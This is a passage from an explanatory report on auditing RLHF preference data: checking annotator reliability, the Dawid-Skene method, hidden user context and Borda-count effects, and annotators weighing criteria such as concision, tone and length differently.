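A developer can check annotators by mixing in test pairs in which one response is known to be better and counting how often each annotator picks it. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, someone clicking at random will pass less than 1% of the time, while a careful annotator who gets 90% right will fail about 4% of the time. But developers usually choose obvious pairs, which don't show whether annotators check facts. Hosking and colleagues used misplaced responses as a test of this kind, and their workers did very well on it but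 still overlooked most factual errors. To test fact-checking, a developer needs pairs in which the worse response makes a plausible false claim.

**Hidden repeats.** Showing an annotator the same pair again later exposes random clicking and some slips. If an annotator slips on 5% of pairs and would otherwise always choose the same way, about 90% of their repeated labels will match. An annotator who never slips but has weak preferences on a few pairs would produce the same result. Repeats don't reveal mistakes that the annotator makes both times, for instance by asking the same chatbot.

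Two 300-word responses take almost two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a **time per item** of 15 seconds is suspicious. The label may still be right if one response is nonsense from its first line. A long time is weak evidence of careful reading, since people leave windows open. In Wen and colleagues' study, readers used their full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), yet both groups made more mistakes judging the model's output after RLHF than before it.

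**Signs of AI use.** Cox reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. They may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, and they must not tell annotators what made them suspicious. This secrecy makes AI use harder to hide, but it also makes a false accusation harder to answer, and the stakes for the worker can be high. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that marked individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating".

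**Returning contested labels.** The most direct check is to ask the annotator to judge the pair again, with the responses in a new order and no hint that anyone disagreed. If they make the same choice, the auditor shows them the fact they missed and asks once more. Changing the label on the first repeat suggests a slip, a misreading or a weak preference. Changing it only after seeing the fact suggests they hadn't noticed an error. An annotator who keeps the label both times probably does want something different from those who disagreed.

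However, annotators who fear for their jobs may withdraw any label that is challenged. One of the Google contractors in the Fortune report described a "culture of fear". Auditors can test for this by also challenging some labels that nobody disputes. If annotators withdraw those just as readily, their withdrawals are weak evidence of mistakes. Challenging only disputed labels also can't find a mistake that every annotator makes, because nobody disputes the resulting label.

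### The Dawid-Skene method

When several people label the same pairs, a statistician can estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method, a form of expectation-maximisation, in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, uses that guess to estimate each annotator's accuracy, uses those accuracies to improve the labels, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

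Here five invented annotators label six pairs, choosing response A or B:

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | A | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

The majority labels are the first guess. Ana and Ben each match the majority on five of the six pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 5/6. Cleo, Dev and Eve each match it on four, so theirs is 4/6.

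The next step weighs the votes. If A and B are equally likely beforehand and people make mistakes independently, each vote multiplies the odds for its response by

accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

That factor is 5 for Ana and Ben and 2 for the others. On pair 6, B gets 5 × 5 = 25 and A gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The probability that B is the true label is 25/33, or 76%, because the labels of the two more accurate annotators outweigh those of the other three. The majority label now has a probability of 93% on pair 4 and 98% on each of the remaining pairs.

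To finish the round, the statistician updates each annotator's estimated accuracy by averaging the probabilities that their labels are correct. Ana's and Ben's accuracies rise to 93%, Cleo's and Dev's fall to 55%, and Eve's falls to 53%. With these new estimates, the probability of B on pair 6 rises to 99%. That is far too high for only six pairs, and it happens because the calculation uses rough estimates of accuracy as if they were exact.

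The full method gives each annotator a separate error rate for each possible true label, which helps if someone tends to favour, say, the response on the left.

HH-RLHF normally has one label per pair, so there are no votes to weigh. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt the method to such data by using the language model in training as a second opinion. Their confidence in a label is

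p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded preference and r is the annotator's estimated reliability. If r is 0.8 and p is 0.3, confidence in the label is 63%. If p is only 0.1, it falls to 31%. The annotator's new reliability is the average confidence in all their labels. Cao and colleagues prove that this recovers annotators' true reliability if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly, which is a lot to ask of a model that is learning from the same labels.

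### When disagreement counts as error

Both methods assume that every pair has one true label. Cao and colleagues define it as the label a pair would have without annotation errors, which doesn't account for two people choosing different labels because they want different things.

Suppose ten annotators never make a mistake, but seven prefer short answers and three prefer long ones. They label ten pairs. In five, the responses differ only in length, and in the other five, everyone prefers the same response. If we measure accuracy against the majority vote, the seven are 100% accurate and the three are 50% accurate. An accuracy of 50% gives a factor of 1, so the three annotators' votes have no effect, even on questions unrelated to length. If all ten pairs differed only in length, the three would have an accuracy of zero, and their votes for a long answer would count as evidence for the short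 one.

Reversing the votes is the right way to treat a saboteur, because someone who always picks the worst response then becomes as informative as an honest annotator. But nobody can tell a saboteur from a person with unusual taste by their votes alone. Removing annotators who often disagree with others, as NVIDIA's researchers did for HelpSteer2, is cruder and has the same weakness.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes stable habits like this among annotators who judged whether one statement follows from another. One profile describes a cautious annotator who avoids strong labels and points out when the context is unclear. If most other annotators are bolder, the Dawid-Skene method will record that caution as a tendency to make errors.

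The method can also penalise the only annotator who is right. If four annotators accept an invented citation and a fifth looks it up and rejects it, the fifth is outvoted and then given a lower accuracy estimate for disagreeing. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen often with factual errors, especially in confident text. Annotators who use the same chatbot cause a similar problem, because the calculation treats their matching votes as independent evidence.

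Test pairs with known answers help identify mistakes, provided that some of them require fact-checking, because the statistician can determine the correct labels for those in advance. It also helps to look at which pairs an annotator seems to have gotten wrong. Slips should be scattered across the dataset, while a difference in taste will tend to show up on pairs that share a feature, such as a large gap in length between the two responses. Sending a few of the apparent mistakes back to the annotator would show whether they want to change their answers.

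## Missing context about the user and the conversation

An annotator can read two responses carefully, check every fact and still be unable to tell which is better, because that depends on something the prompt leaves out. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks what to visit in San Diego, gets a list that includes the zoo, and asks for more ideas. The chosen response suggests Lego Land and repeats the zoo. The rejected one suggests shopping in the North Park neighbourhood and trying the local craft beer. Yeh and colleagues point out that someone who likes shopping would prefer the rejected response, while a Lego fan would prefer the chosen one. Repeating the zoo is a flaw for any user, but it would hardly matter to a family whose children love Lego.

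Annotators may also not know what the user means. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to the database software. In one response the model described itself as a robust, scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators also can't judge a response to a request such as "make it shorter" without the earlier conversation. The value of a clarifying question depends on the answer it leads to, which annotators normally don't see.

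In HH-RLHF, the annotators wrote the prompts themselves, so whoever labelled the San Diego pair may have known that they liked Lego. In that case, the context is missing only later, when auditors have to guess it and the reward model receives only the text. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 mainly use prompts from real users, so their annotators usually have to guess it too.

### How common underspecified prompts are

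A prompt is underspecified if it leaves out information that would change which response is better. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 prompts from five datasets that researchers use to test language models. GPT-4o labeled 18% as lacking essential information ("What is the best team in the league?"), 19% as asking for an opinion, and 76% as open-ended. It labeled fewer than 2% as ambiguous in the sense of having several possible meanings. These categories overlap, and "open-ended" covers many prompts that most people would find clear enough. By a stricter count, three language models all judged that 1,881 of the prompts (53%) needed more context.

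People can find a lot of ambiguity when they look for it. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses a collection of real Google queries with short factual answers, about 56% of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. But not every underspecified prompt divides annotators, and unclear tasks played a part in only about a fifth of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

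### How averaging hides a preference

If the labels don't record the context, they show only an average over contexts:

P(A over B) = Σ P(c) × P(A over B | c)

Here c is a context, such as "the visitor likes Lego". P(c) is the share of labels with that context, and P(A over B | c) is the chance that someone in that context prefers A to B.

Suppose half the people who label the San Diego pair like Lego, half like shopping, and each picks the response that matches their taste 90% of the time. The Lego Land response then wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 of the labels, or 50%. Random labeling would produce the same result, and a Bradley-Terry model would give the two responses equal scores, although every annotator has a clear preference.

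Having annotators label the same comparison twice would distinguish those who follow a stable preference 90% of the time from those who choose at random. The first group would repeat their choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the second 50%. This works only if annotators judge by their own preferences. An annotator who imagines a different user each time would look the same as one who chooses at random.

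An uneven mix of annotators causes a different problem. If 80% of them like Lego, Lego Land wins 74% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score it higher. That score is a poor guide if the assistant's users are evenly divided. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves that the error in a reward model's score gap is at most the sum of its error about what people want in each context and its error about how common each context is. Suppose a model correctly gives each kind of visitor's own option a lead of 2.2 points, but weights the two kinds as if 80% of users like Lego when only 50% do. It will put Lego Land 1.3 points ahead on average, when the true average gap is zero. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not correct this.

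### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for any information that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive. This can include the user's tastes, the annotator's identity, or the question the annotator had to answer.

When labels depend on missing context about the user or the conversation, a Bradley-Terry model trained on them provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its chance of beating another response, averaged over all alternatives and annotators. The proof assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs.

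This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, 80% of whom come from higher-income families. One possible response describes the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The values below are invented, and each student prefers whichever response is worth more to them:

| Response | Value to higher-income students (80%) | Value to lower-income students (20%) | Average value | Average chance of winning |
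|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 3 | 20 | 6.4 | 20% |

The grant has the highest average value, but training ranks it last because it loses four out of five comparisons. The labels record which response won, but not by how much. If the grant were worth only 6 to lower-income students, every label would stay the same, but its average value would fall to 3.6, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many labels it has.

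A response can also lose even though most people prefer it. Suppose a third response to the San Diego question is a badly written version of the shopping answer. If 55% of annotators rank Lego Land first and the badly written version last, and the other 45% rank Lego Land last, then Lego Land beats each of the others 55% of the time. The good shopping answer beats Lego Land only 45% of the time, but it always beats the badly written version, so its average win rate is 72.5%. Training therefore ranks the good shopping answer first, although Lego Land would win if the badly written version were removed.

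The theorem describes practice only loosely, because real datasets often have only two responses per prompt. The Borda winner of a single pair is the majority's choice, and the reward model has to generalise across prompts. Hidden context is harmless if it acts like ordinary noise, independent and equally spread for every response, because training then recovers the ranking by average value. The Pell Grant breaks this condition because its value varies far more between students than the value of essay tips does.

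Training on numerical ratings would recover the average if people reported the true value of each response. But people use rating scales differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also tested whether hidden context can be detected in HH-RLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward models predict a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. From these spreads they estimated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explains. One version of the method gave 89% for the helpful labels alone, 77% for the harmless labels alone, and 53% for the two combined. Another version gave 63%, 53% and 41%, so the figures are useful for comparing datasets but mean little on their own.

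### What changes when judges see the context

Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens when people receive the missing context. They used language models to generate this context as a list of follow-up questions and answers, with about nine questions on average. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question is whether the user has hypertension, with the answer "yes". In a check on 154 prompts, people considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

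Three people then judged each pair of responses, for 100 prompts and three pairs of models. Agreement here is the share of judgments that match the majority:

| Models compared | No context | Context for the judges | Context for the judges and the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

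Agreement rose with context in all six comparisons, but only the rise from 66.0% to 74.7% is statistically significant. Three people choosing at random between two responses would score 75% on this measure, or about 63% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. People therefore agreed about as often as chance would predict without context, and not much more often with it.

Some of the gain may come from working through a checklist rather than from the context itself. People who received the context had to check each response against every answer in the list before choosing. That checking alone could make judgments more consistent, and it may also explain why their written reasons mentioned style, tone or length less often.

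Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse which of two models wins. With human judges, this happened only when the models had also seen the context and written new responses. When humans judged the original responses, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% with it, and the winners of the other two comparisons also stayed the same. When language models judged the original responses, adding context reversed the winner in all three comparisons. The human result matters more for an audit of existing labels, and it suggests that context would change some individual verdicts without changing the overall totals much.

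Pitis and colleagues studied pairs of responses in which the better response depends on the context. In one pair, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, which suits a nutrition class, and the other covers the economics of pizza, which suits a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote thousands of such pairs, each with two contexts that favour opposite responses, so no model can do better than 50% without context. In a small check, people who saw the context picked the intended response 95% to 97% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo picked it 90% of the time when the context was a one-sentence criterion, but only 75% when it was a description of the user's situation. Pitis and colleagues designed the pairs to be easy to judge, so context would probably have a smaller effect on ordinary pairs.

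Guessing the context is much less useful than knowing it. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and had GPT-4 guess a plausible context from each prompt and its two responses. A reward model they had trained to use context matched 78% of the votes with the guess and 77% without it. When GPT-4 saw the vote before describing the context, the reward model matched 91%, though such a description can reveal the vote.

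A person's other choices may be a better source of information about them. In a simulation with five invented users, the same reward model predicted 53% of preferences with no information about the user. It predicted 64% with a profile that GPT-4 inferred from two of the user's choices, 76% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the true profile. This is a good reason to record which labels in a dataset came from the same person.

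Missing context can determine whether advice about health or money is safe. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues collected advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked professionals to write profiles of people who might ask for it. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7. For highly vulnerable people, such as those with low income, heavy debt and little support, the average fell from about 5 (safe) without the profile to about 3 (somewhat unsafe) with it. For people with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed the same or rose. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

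Annotators can still disagree when they have a full description of the situation. For *PairPref*, two annotators agreed in 99% of 400 written-out situations on whether a user's stored preference applied, but the researchers had revised many of the situations beforehand. *BenchPreS* (2026), a similar benchmark, kept only the cases on which all three annotators agreed. It dropped, for example, cases about whether a distinctive formatting style suits formal correspondence. Some annotators may think such a style makes a message easier to read, while others may consider it inappropriate.

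### Judging a response by what happens next

Annotators who see only the next response tend to prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question, even if the answer rests on a wrong guess about what the user meant. (Some people also just dislike being asked questions.) Zhang, Knox and Choi therefore propose letting the conversation run for another turn before anyone chooses. For example, if a question mentions football, the assistant might ask which sport the user means. Each annotator replies according to what they had in mind, reads the final answer, and judges whether it is the one they wanted. The response that satisfies the most annotators wins. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the assistant doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

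They tested this with simulated users, each of whom wanted one of the known answers to a factual question. Three small models trained on the resulting labels scored 33 to 37 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the final answers matched what the users wanted. The same models scored 28 to 31 when trained on labels from a reward model that judged only the clarifying question.

That comparison favours the new method, because its labels drew on the correct answers and the reward model's did not. The gain was also larger on questions with only one reading (about 7 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points). It should be larger on ambiguous questions if the benefit came mainly from finding out what the user meant. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, so their replies may have given hints even after the researchers removed those that contained it.

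In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini simulates the user for a few more turns after each candidate response, and the software scores the whole conversation for task success, brevity and engagement. In simulated document editing, scoring the whole conversation produced better results than applying a similar score to the next response alone. Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowdworkers write documents with an AI assistant. Those who used the model trained this way were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. The crowdworker study is stronger evidence than the simulation, although it covers only one kind of task.

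Sometimes the missing information is how things turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with a chatbot for an item that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. People who used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average after deciding whether to buy. When buyers learned whether the item met the requirement, the average fell to 2.65, and 64% regretted their purchase. For a chatbot trained on judgments made after the outcome was known, the average barely changed (3.69 before, 3.71 after), and 23% regretted buying. As with the mistakes in the previous section, people changed their ratings after learning a fact, but these shoppers had no way to check that fact when they first rated the chatbot.

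The training labels in all three projects came from models, including a Llama model that played the shopper for Liang and colleagues. Simulated users are cheap, but their errors can be hard to notice. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user may look reasonable and still lack what a model needs to reproduce that person's behaviour. The paper finds these gaps by comparing the simulated conversation with the real one. A developer who uses simulated users to label clarifying questions could run the same check on a few hundred real conversations.

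### What an annotation task can show

The system already has the whole conversation, the date, the user's language, and any standing instructions to the assistant, so this context is the easiest to show annotators. The user's purpose is harder to get. Developers can ask users to add a sentence about why they are asking, or have annotators write prompts about their own lives and judge the responses. Annotators then don't have to guess the purpose, but their judgments can still be inconsistent. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and they still often failed to repeat their choices. Detailed user profiles raise privacy problems, because the facts that matter most are often about health and money.

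When a task leaves out context, annotators fill it in themselves. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes how two annotators judging whether one sentence follows from another can assume different unstated facts and reach different but reasonable answers. Someone who labels the San Diego pair without knowing the user has to imagine one, and may imagine a different user next time.

If annotators all imagine the same user, their labels will agree and look reliable even when most real users are different. Telling them to answer "as if they were the user" doesn't show whether they guessed correctly. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected ratings of conversations from the people who took part in them and from three outsiders given this kind of instruction. Collecting both kinds of rating for even a small sample would show a developer how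 far to trust the outsiders' ratings.

The reward model also needs whatever context the annotators see. If half of them learn that the visitor has children and half learn that the visitor is travelling alone, each label may be right for its context, but a reward model that receives only the prompt will again learn an average of the two. The finished assistant is limited in the same way, since it has only the information that users provide. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the prompt, the advice still scored as less safe when judged with the full profile than without it. This was true both for facts that users said they would mention and for facts that professionals considered most relevant.

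Auditors can test whether missing context caused a disagreement over a label by showing the same pair of responses to two similar groups of annotators and giving each group a different context, such as "travelling with a seven-year-old" or "wants to buy clothes". If each group largely agrees but the groups choose opposite responses, the original annotators probably disagreed because they made different assumptions about who was asking. If annotators still disagree within each group, they probably differ about what makes a good answer.

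## Different criteria: concision, tone and precision

Two careful annotators who know the same facts about a user can still choose opposite responses because they value different qualities in an answer. Yeh and colleagues give the example of an HH-RLHF pair about e-books, in which one response asks a clarifying question and the other makes a quick, imprecise recommendation. An annotator who wants a recommendation that fits will choose the question, while one who prefers an immediate answer will choose the recommendation.

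A criterion is a quality by which people judge responses, such as precision or concision. One response is often better than another on one criterion and worse on a different one, so annotators have to weigh the criteria against each other, and the label records only their overall preference.

### Four trade-offs

Clarifying questions delay an answer to improve it. In another HH-RLHF pair, a user who wants cleaner laundry says they soak white clothes in bleach and scrub T-shirts with soap. The chosen response asks seven more questions, including ones about water temperature, fabric softener and drying. The rejected one gives general tips at once. Yeh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether annotators care more about a precise answer or a short exchange. But the assistant had already questioned the user one turn earlier, so even an annotator who usually welcomes clarifying questions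 might have lost patience. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges penalise requests for clarification even on unclear prompts that divide people.

Concision can conflict with detail, and sometimes with friendliness. In one example, a user says thanks for a pizza recipe. The chosen response offers help with other recipes, and the rejected one just says "No problem. Enjoy your pizza!" Yeh and colleagues use this pair to show engagement conflicting with conciseness, but their codebook also lists conversational closings under subjectivity, so a second coder might have put it there.

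Preferences about tone can reverse from one dataset to another. Movva and colleagues found that informal language or slang raises a response's win rate by 7 percentage points on Reddit. In PRISM, where the researchers encouraged people to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, a neutral, formal tone raises the win rate by 9 points. Different people labeled the two datasets, but they also judged different conversations, and the same person may enjoy jokes on a forum and dislike them in an answer about abortion. Developers who combine such datasets train on opposite preferences about tone, with no record of when each applies.

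Annotators also have to weigh one kind of flaw against another. In one pair, a user asks whether a dog whistle would make the neighbourhood dogs react. The chosen response explains "dog whistle" as a political term, which doesn't help. The rejected one describes the actual whistle, which might help the user bother the dogs. The label depends on whether the annotator objects more to irrelevance or to possible harm.

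### The weighted-criteria model

A simple model can describe all of these choices. Let Δ_k be how much better response A is than response B on criterion k, and let w_k be how much the annotator cares about that criterion. The annotator chooses A if this sum is positive and B if it is negative:

Σ w_k · Δ_k

Suppose two annotators agree that response A is one point more precise than response B and one point less concise. The first annotator weights precision at 0.7 and concision at 0.3, gets 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and chooses A. The second has the opposite weights, gets 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and chooses B.

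Real annotators are less consistent than this. If we treat the sum as a score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, the first annotator has a 60% chance of choosing A and the second has a 40% chance. If both label the pair twice, each will repeat their own choice 52% of the time, and they will match each other 48% of the time. An auditor would need more than a thousand comparisons of each kind to tell those two rates apart. If the responses differed five times as much on both criteria, the rates would be 79% and 21%, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough. Auditors should therefore test for different weights using pairs in which each response is much better than the other on one criterion.

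In the model, criteria add up and more of a good quality is always better. Neither assumption is quite true, since concision hardly matters if the answer is wrong, and an answer can be too short.

### Different weights or different meanings

Annotators who disagree about which response is more helpful may mean different things by "helpful". Suppose a user has just failed a driving test. Response A explains how to book another, and response B consoles the user. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose A, and one who takes it to mean supportive will choose B. If "helpful" is the only criterion, both annotators give it the same weight, but Δ is positive for one and negative for the other.

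If the form instead listed "informative" and "supportive" as separate criteria, the same two people would probably agree that A is more informative and B more supportive, and their disagreement would appear as a difference in how much weight they give each criterion. So whether a disagreement counts as being about meaning or about weights depends partly on how finely the form divides the criteria.

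The distinction still matters in practice, because a better question can remove only the differences that come from annotators interpreting a criterion differently. To detect these, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators how they interpret the criterion, or using differential item functioning, a technique from educational testing. The analyst compares people from different groups who answer most questions alike and looks for questions they answer differently.

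A developer could also explain the intended meaning, then ask the annotator which response fits it and which one they would rather receive. An annotator who had only misunderstood the word should now choose the same response both times, while one who wants consolation can agree that A is more informative and still prefer B.

### Rating each criterion separately

The most direct test is to have annotators rate both responses on each criterion before they choose. The table shows invented ratings for two pairs, with positive numbers favouring A:

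| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Precision +1, concision −1, chooses A | Precision +1, concision −1, chooses B | Different weights |
| Second pair | Precision +1, concision −1, chooses A | Precision −1, concision −1, chooses B | Different definitions or perceptions of precision |

If annotators agree on the ratings for each criterion but not on the overall choice, they weigh the criteria differently. If they disagree on the ratings, they either define a criterion differently or notice different things in the responses, perhaps because one of them missed an error.

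The first conclusion holds only if the form includes every criterion that matters to the annotators. Two people who rate and weight precision and concision identically could still disagree because one dislikes exclamation marks. Ratings can also influence one another, as they seem to have in Hosking and colleagues' experiment with misplaced responses.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best-known datasets with separate ratings for each attribute of a response. For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators scored about 37,000 responses for overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 used the same five attributes. Wang and colleagues compared how strongly each of the other attributes correlates with helpfulness in the two datasets. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

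| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that complexity and verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less. But the correlations are a poor guide to what individual annotators value. Coherence became a weaker predictor because the newer models almost always wrote coherently (the average score was 3.63 out of 4), so coherence scores varied little. The 0.94 correlation for correctness might mean that annotators cared about little else, or that they formed one opinion of each response and used it for both scores.

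The low figure for verbosity is the easiest to misread, because HelpSteer2 annotators clearly did have opinions about verbosity. It was their most common reason for disagreement. We would expect a correlation near zero if some annotators reward long answers and others penalise them, or if nearly everyone prefers a medium length. NVIDIA's filtering of the published scores probably also removed some of the disagreement about length. The test in the first table requires each annotator's own ratings, not averages.

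### What people say they value and what they reward

PRISM records people's stated priorities as well as their ratings. Before talking to any model, participants scored the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89, and most people gave similar scores. Safety averaged 81 and reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, but these scores varied much more between people (standard deviations of 25 and 26, compared with 14 for helpfulness).

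Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants. They measured twelve features of each response's text and estimated how much each one changed a person's rating relative to other responses to the same prompt. This method, which psychologists call policy capturing, in effect estimates the weights in the model above from people's behaviour.

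Seven of the features stood in for the qualities in the survey. The stand-in for factuality, for example, was the density of numbers and capitalised words. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority gave its stand-in hardly any more weight (0.09 rating points, with a standard error of 0.08).

Most of the stand-ins were poor, so these results don't show that people don't know what they want. The stand-in for factuality was almost unrelated to whether participants found a response factual. Chen and colleagues therefore used another measure, based on how other participants had judged each model on the same quality. By that measure, people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to the models that were strong on it. The effect was under one point on a 100-point scale, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.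 This suggests that stated priorities do predict what people reward, but only weakly.

Demographic information was no better. Chen and colleagues could predict which of two responses a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time without knowing anything about that person. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered the accuracy by about half a percentage point. Recording annotators' age and country can show whose labels a dataset contains, but inferring the annotators' criteria from those facts would be risky.

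### The bias towards long answers

Length had the largest effect of the twelve features. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher, after accounting for the other features and for which model had written the response. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusal language subtracted 2.1. The survey had not asked about length, lists and headings, or refusal language.

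People differed a great deal in how much they rewarded length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in six hardly rewards length at all (a weight below 0.06), another one in six gives it a weight above 0.40, and roughly 9% prefer the shorter response, other things being equal. A reward model that learns only the average weight will describe the group correctly but be wrong about length for many people.

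Participants' written comments also differed on length. Chen and colleagues' software detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. It caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder recognised, so the true shares are probably higher. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, which suggests these preferences were fairly stable and not just reactions to one bad response.

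Estimating one person's weight is much harder than showing that people differ. Participants held only about six conversations each, and when the researchers randomly split each person's conversations in half, the weights estimated from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that such a low correlation is expected with so little data, even if the differences are real. A second statistical method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the differences in length preference, so the 0.17 estimate depends on the first method being right. Movva and colleagues had more success with a narrower question, whether someone prefers lists or paragraphs. Seeing up to 16 of a person's conversations slightly improved their predictions of that person's choices.

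Researchers usually treat the preference for length as a bias, meaning that people reward words instead of content. PRISM is consistent with this, because participants rated longer responses as more factual and informative. But they gave a single rating for both qualities, and a longer answer often does contain more information. The typical response in PRISM was also only 57 words long. A preference for 100 words over 50 doesn't imply a preference for 1,000 over 500, which may partly explain why length correlates so weakly with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 (0.08). To find out how much of the preference is a mistake, a researcher would have to add words without adding information and see whether ratings still rise.

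### Criteria on which the responses don't differ

If the two responses in every pair are equal on criterion k, then Δ_k is always zero and any value of w_k fits the labels equally well.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether ordinary responses differ enough to reveal people's values. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers selected three of the four to cover a range of values. For instance, one response to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of faith, and another might say that healing takes time. People's choices varied widely within every country.

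The researchers then collected English responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. Almost all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the preferences of US participants. That figure excludes every case where a participant chose the fourth option, an ordinary response from a Llama model, so it probably overstates how badly typical answers serve people. The evidence that responses lack variety is stronger. Only 15% of sets of four responses sampled from one model in the usual way included any that reflected traditional values. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked the model to write four responses representing "diverse values".

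They produced the responses in Community Alignment this way. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, and at least ten people labelled each of about 2,500 sets of responses. These features make it unusually suitable for studying criteria, because an auditor can check whether people who chose different responses also gave different reasons.

### Should guidelines rank the criteria?

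Developers can prevent many of these disagreements by telling annotators which criterion comes first. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic let each annotator decide how to weigh the criteria.

In the weighted-criteria model, a fixed order gives the first criterion so much weight that the others only break ties. Suppose that without a rule, 70% of annotators would put precision before concision and 30% would do the reverse. On pairs where the two conflict, two random annotators would agree 58% of the time. If everyone followed a rule to put precision first, they would agree every time.

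Supporters of such rules can point out that someone has to choose the weights. Without a rule, the weights depend on who took the job, and a small group of crowdworkers has no better claim than the developer to decide how an assistant should answer millions of people. A published rule at least lets outsiders see and criticise the choice. It also makes quality control easier, because once annotators have agreed to apply a rule, a label that breaks it is a mistake. A developer can then use test pairs and the Dawid-Skene method without confusing unusual taste with poor work.

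The objection is that the higher agreement gives the developer no information about what people want. In the example, 30% of annotators still prefer the concise answer, but their labels no longer reflect that. Describing the dataset as "human preferences" would therefore be misleading, because it records the developer's preferences as applied by humans.

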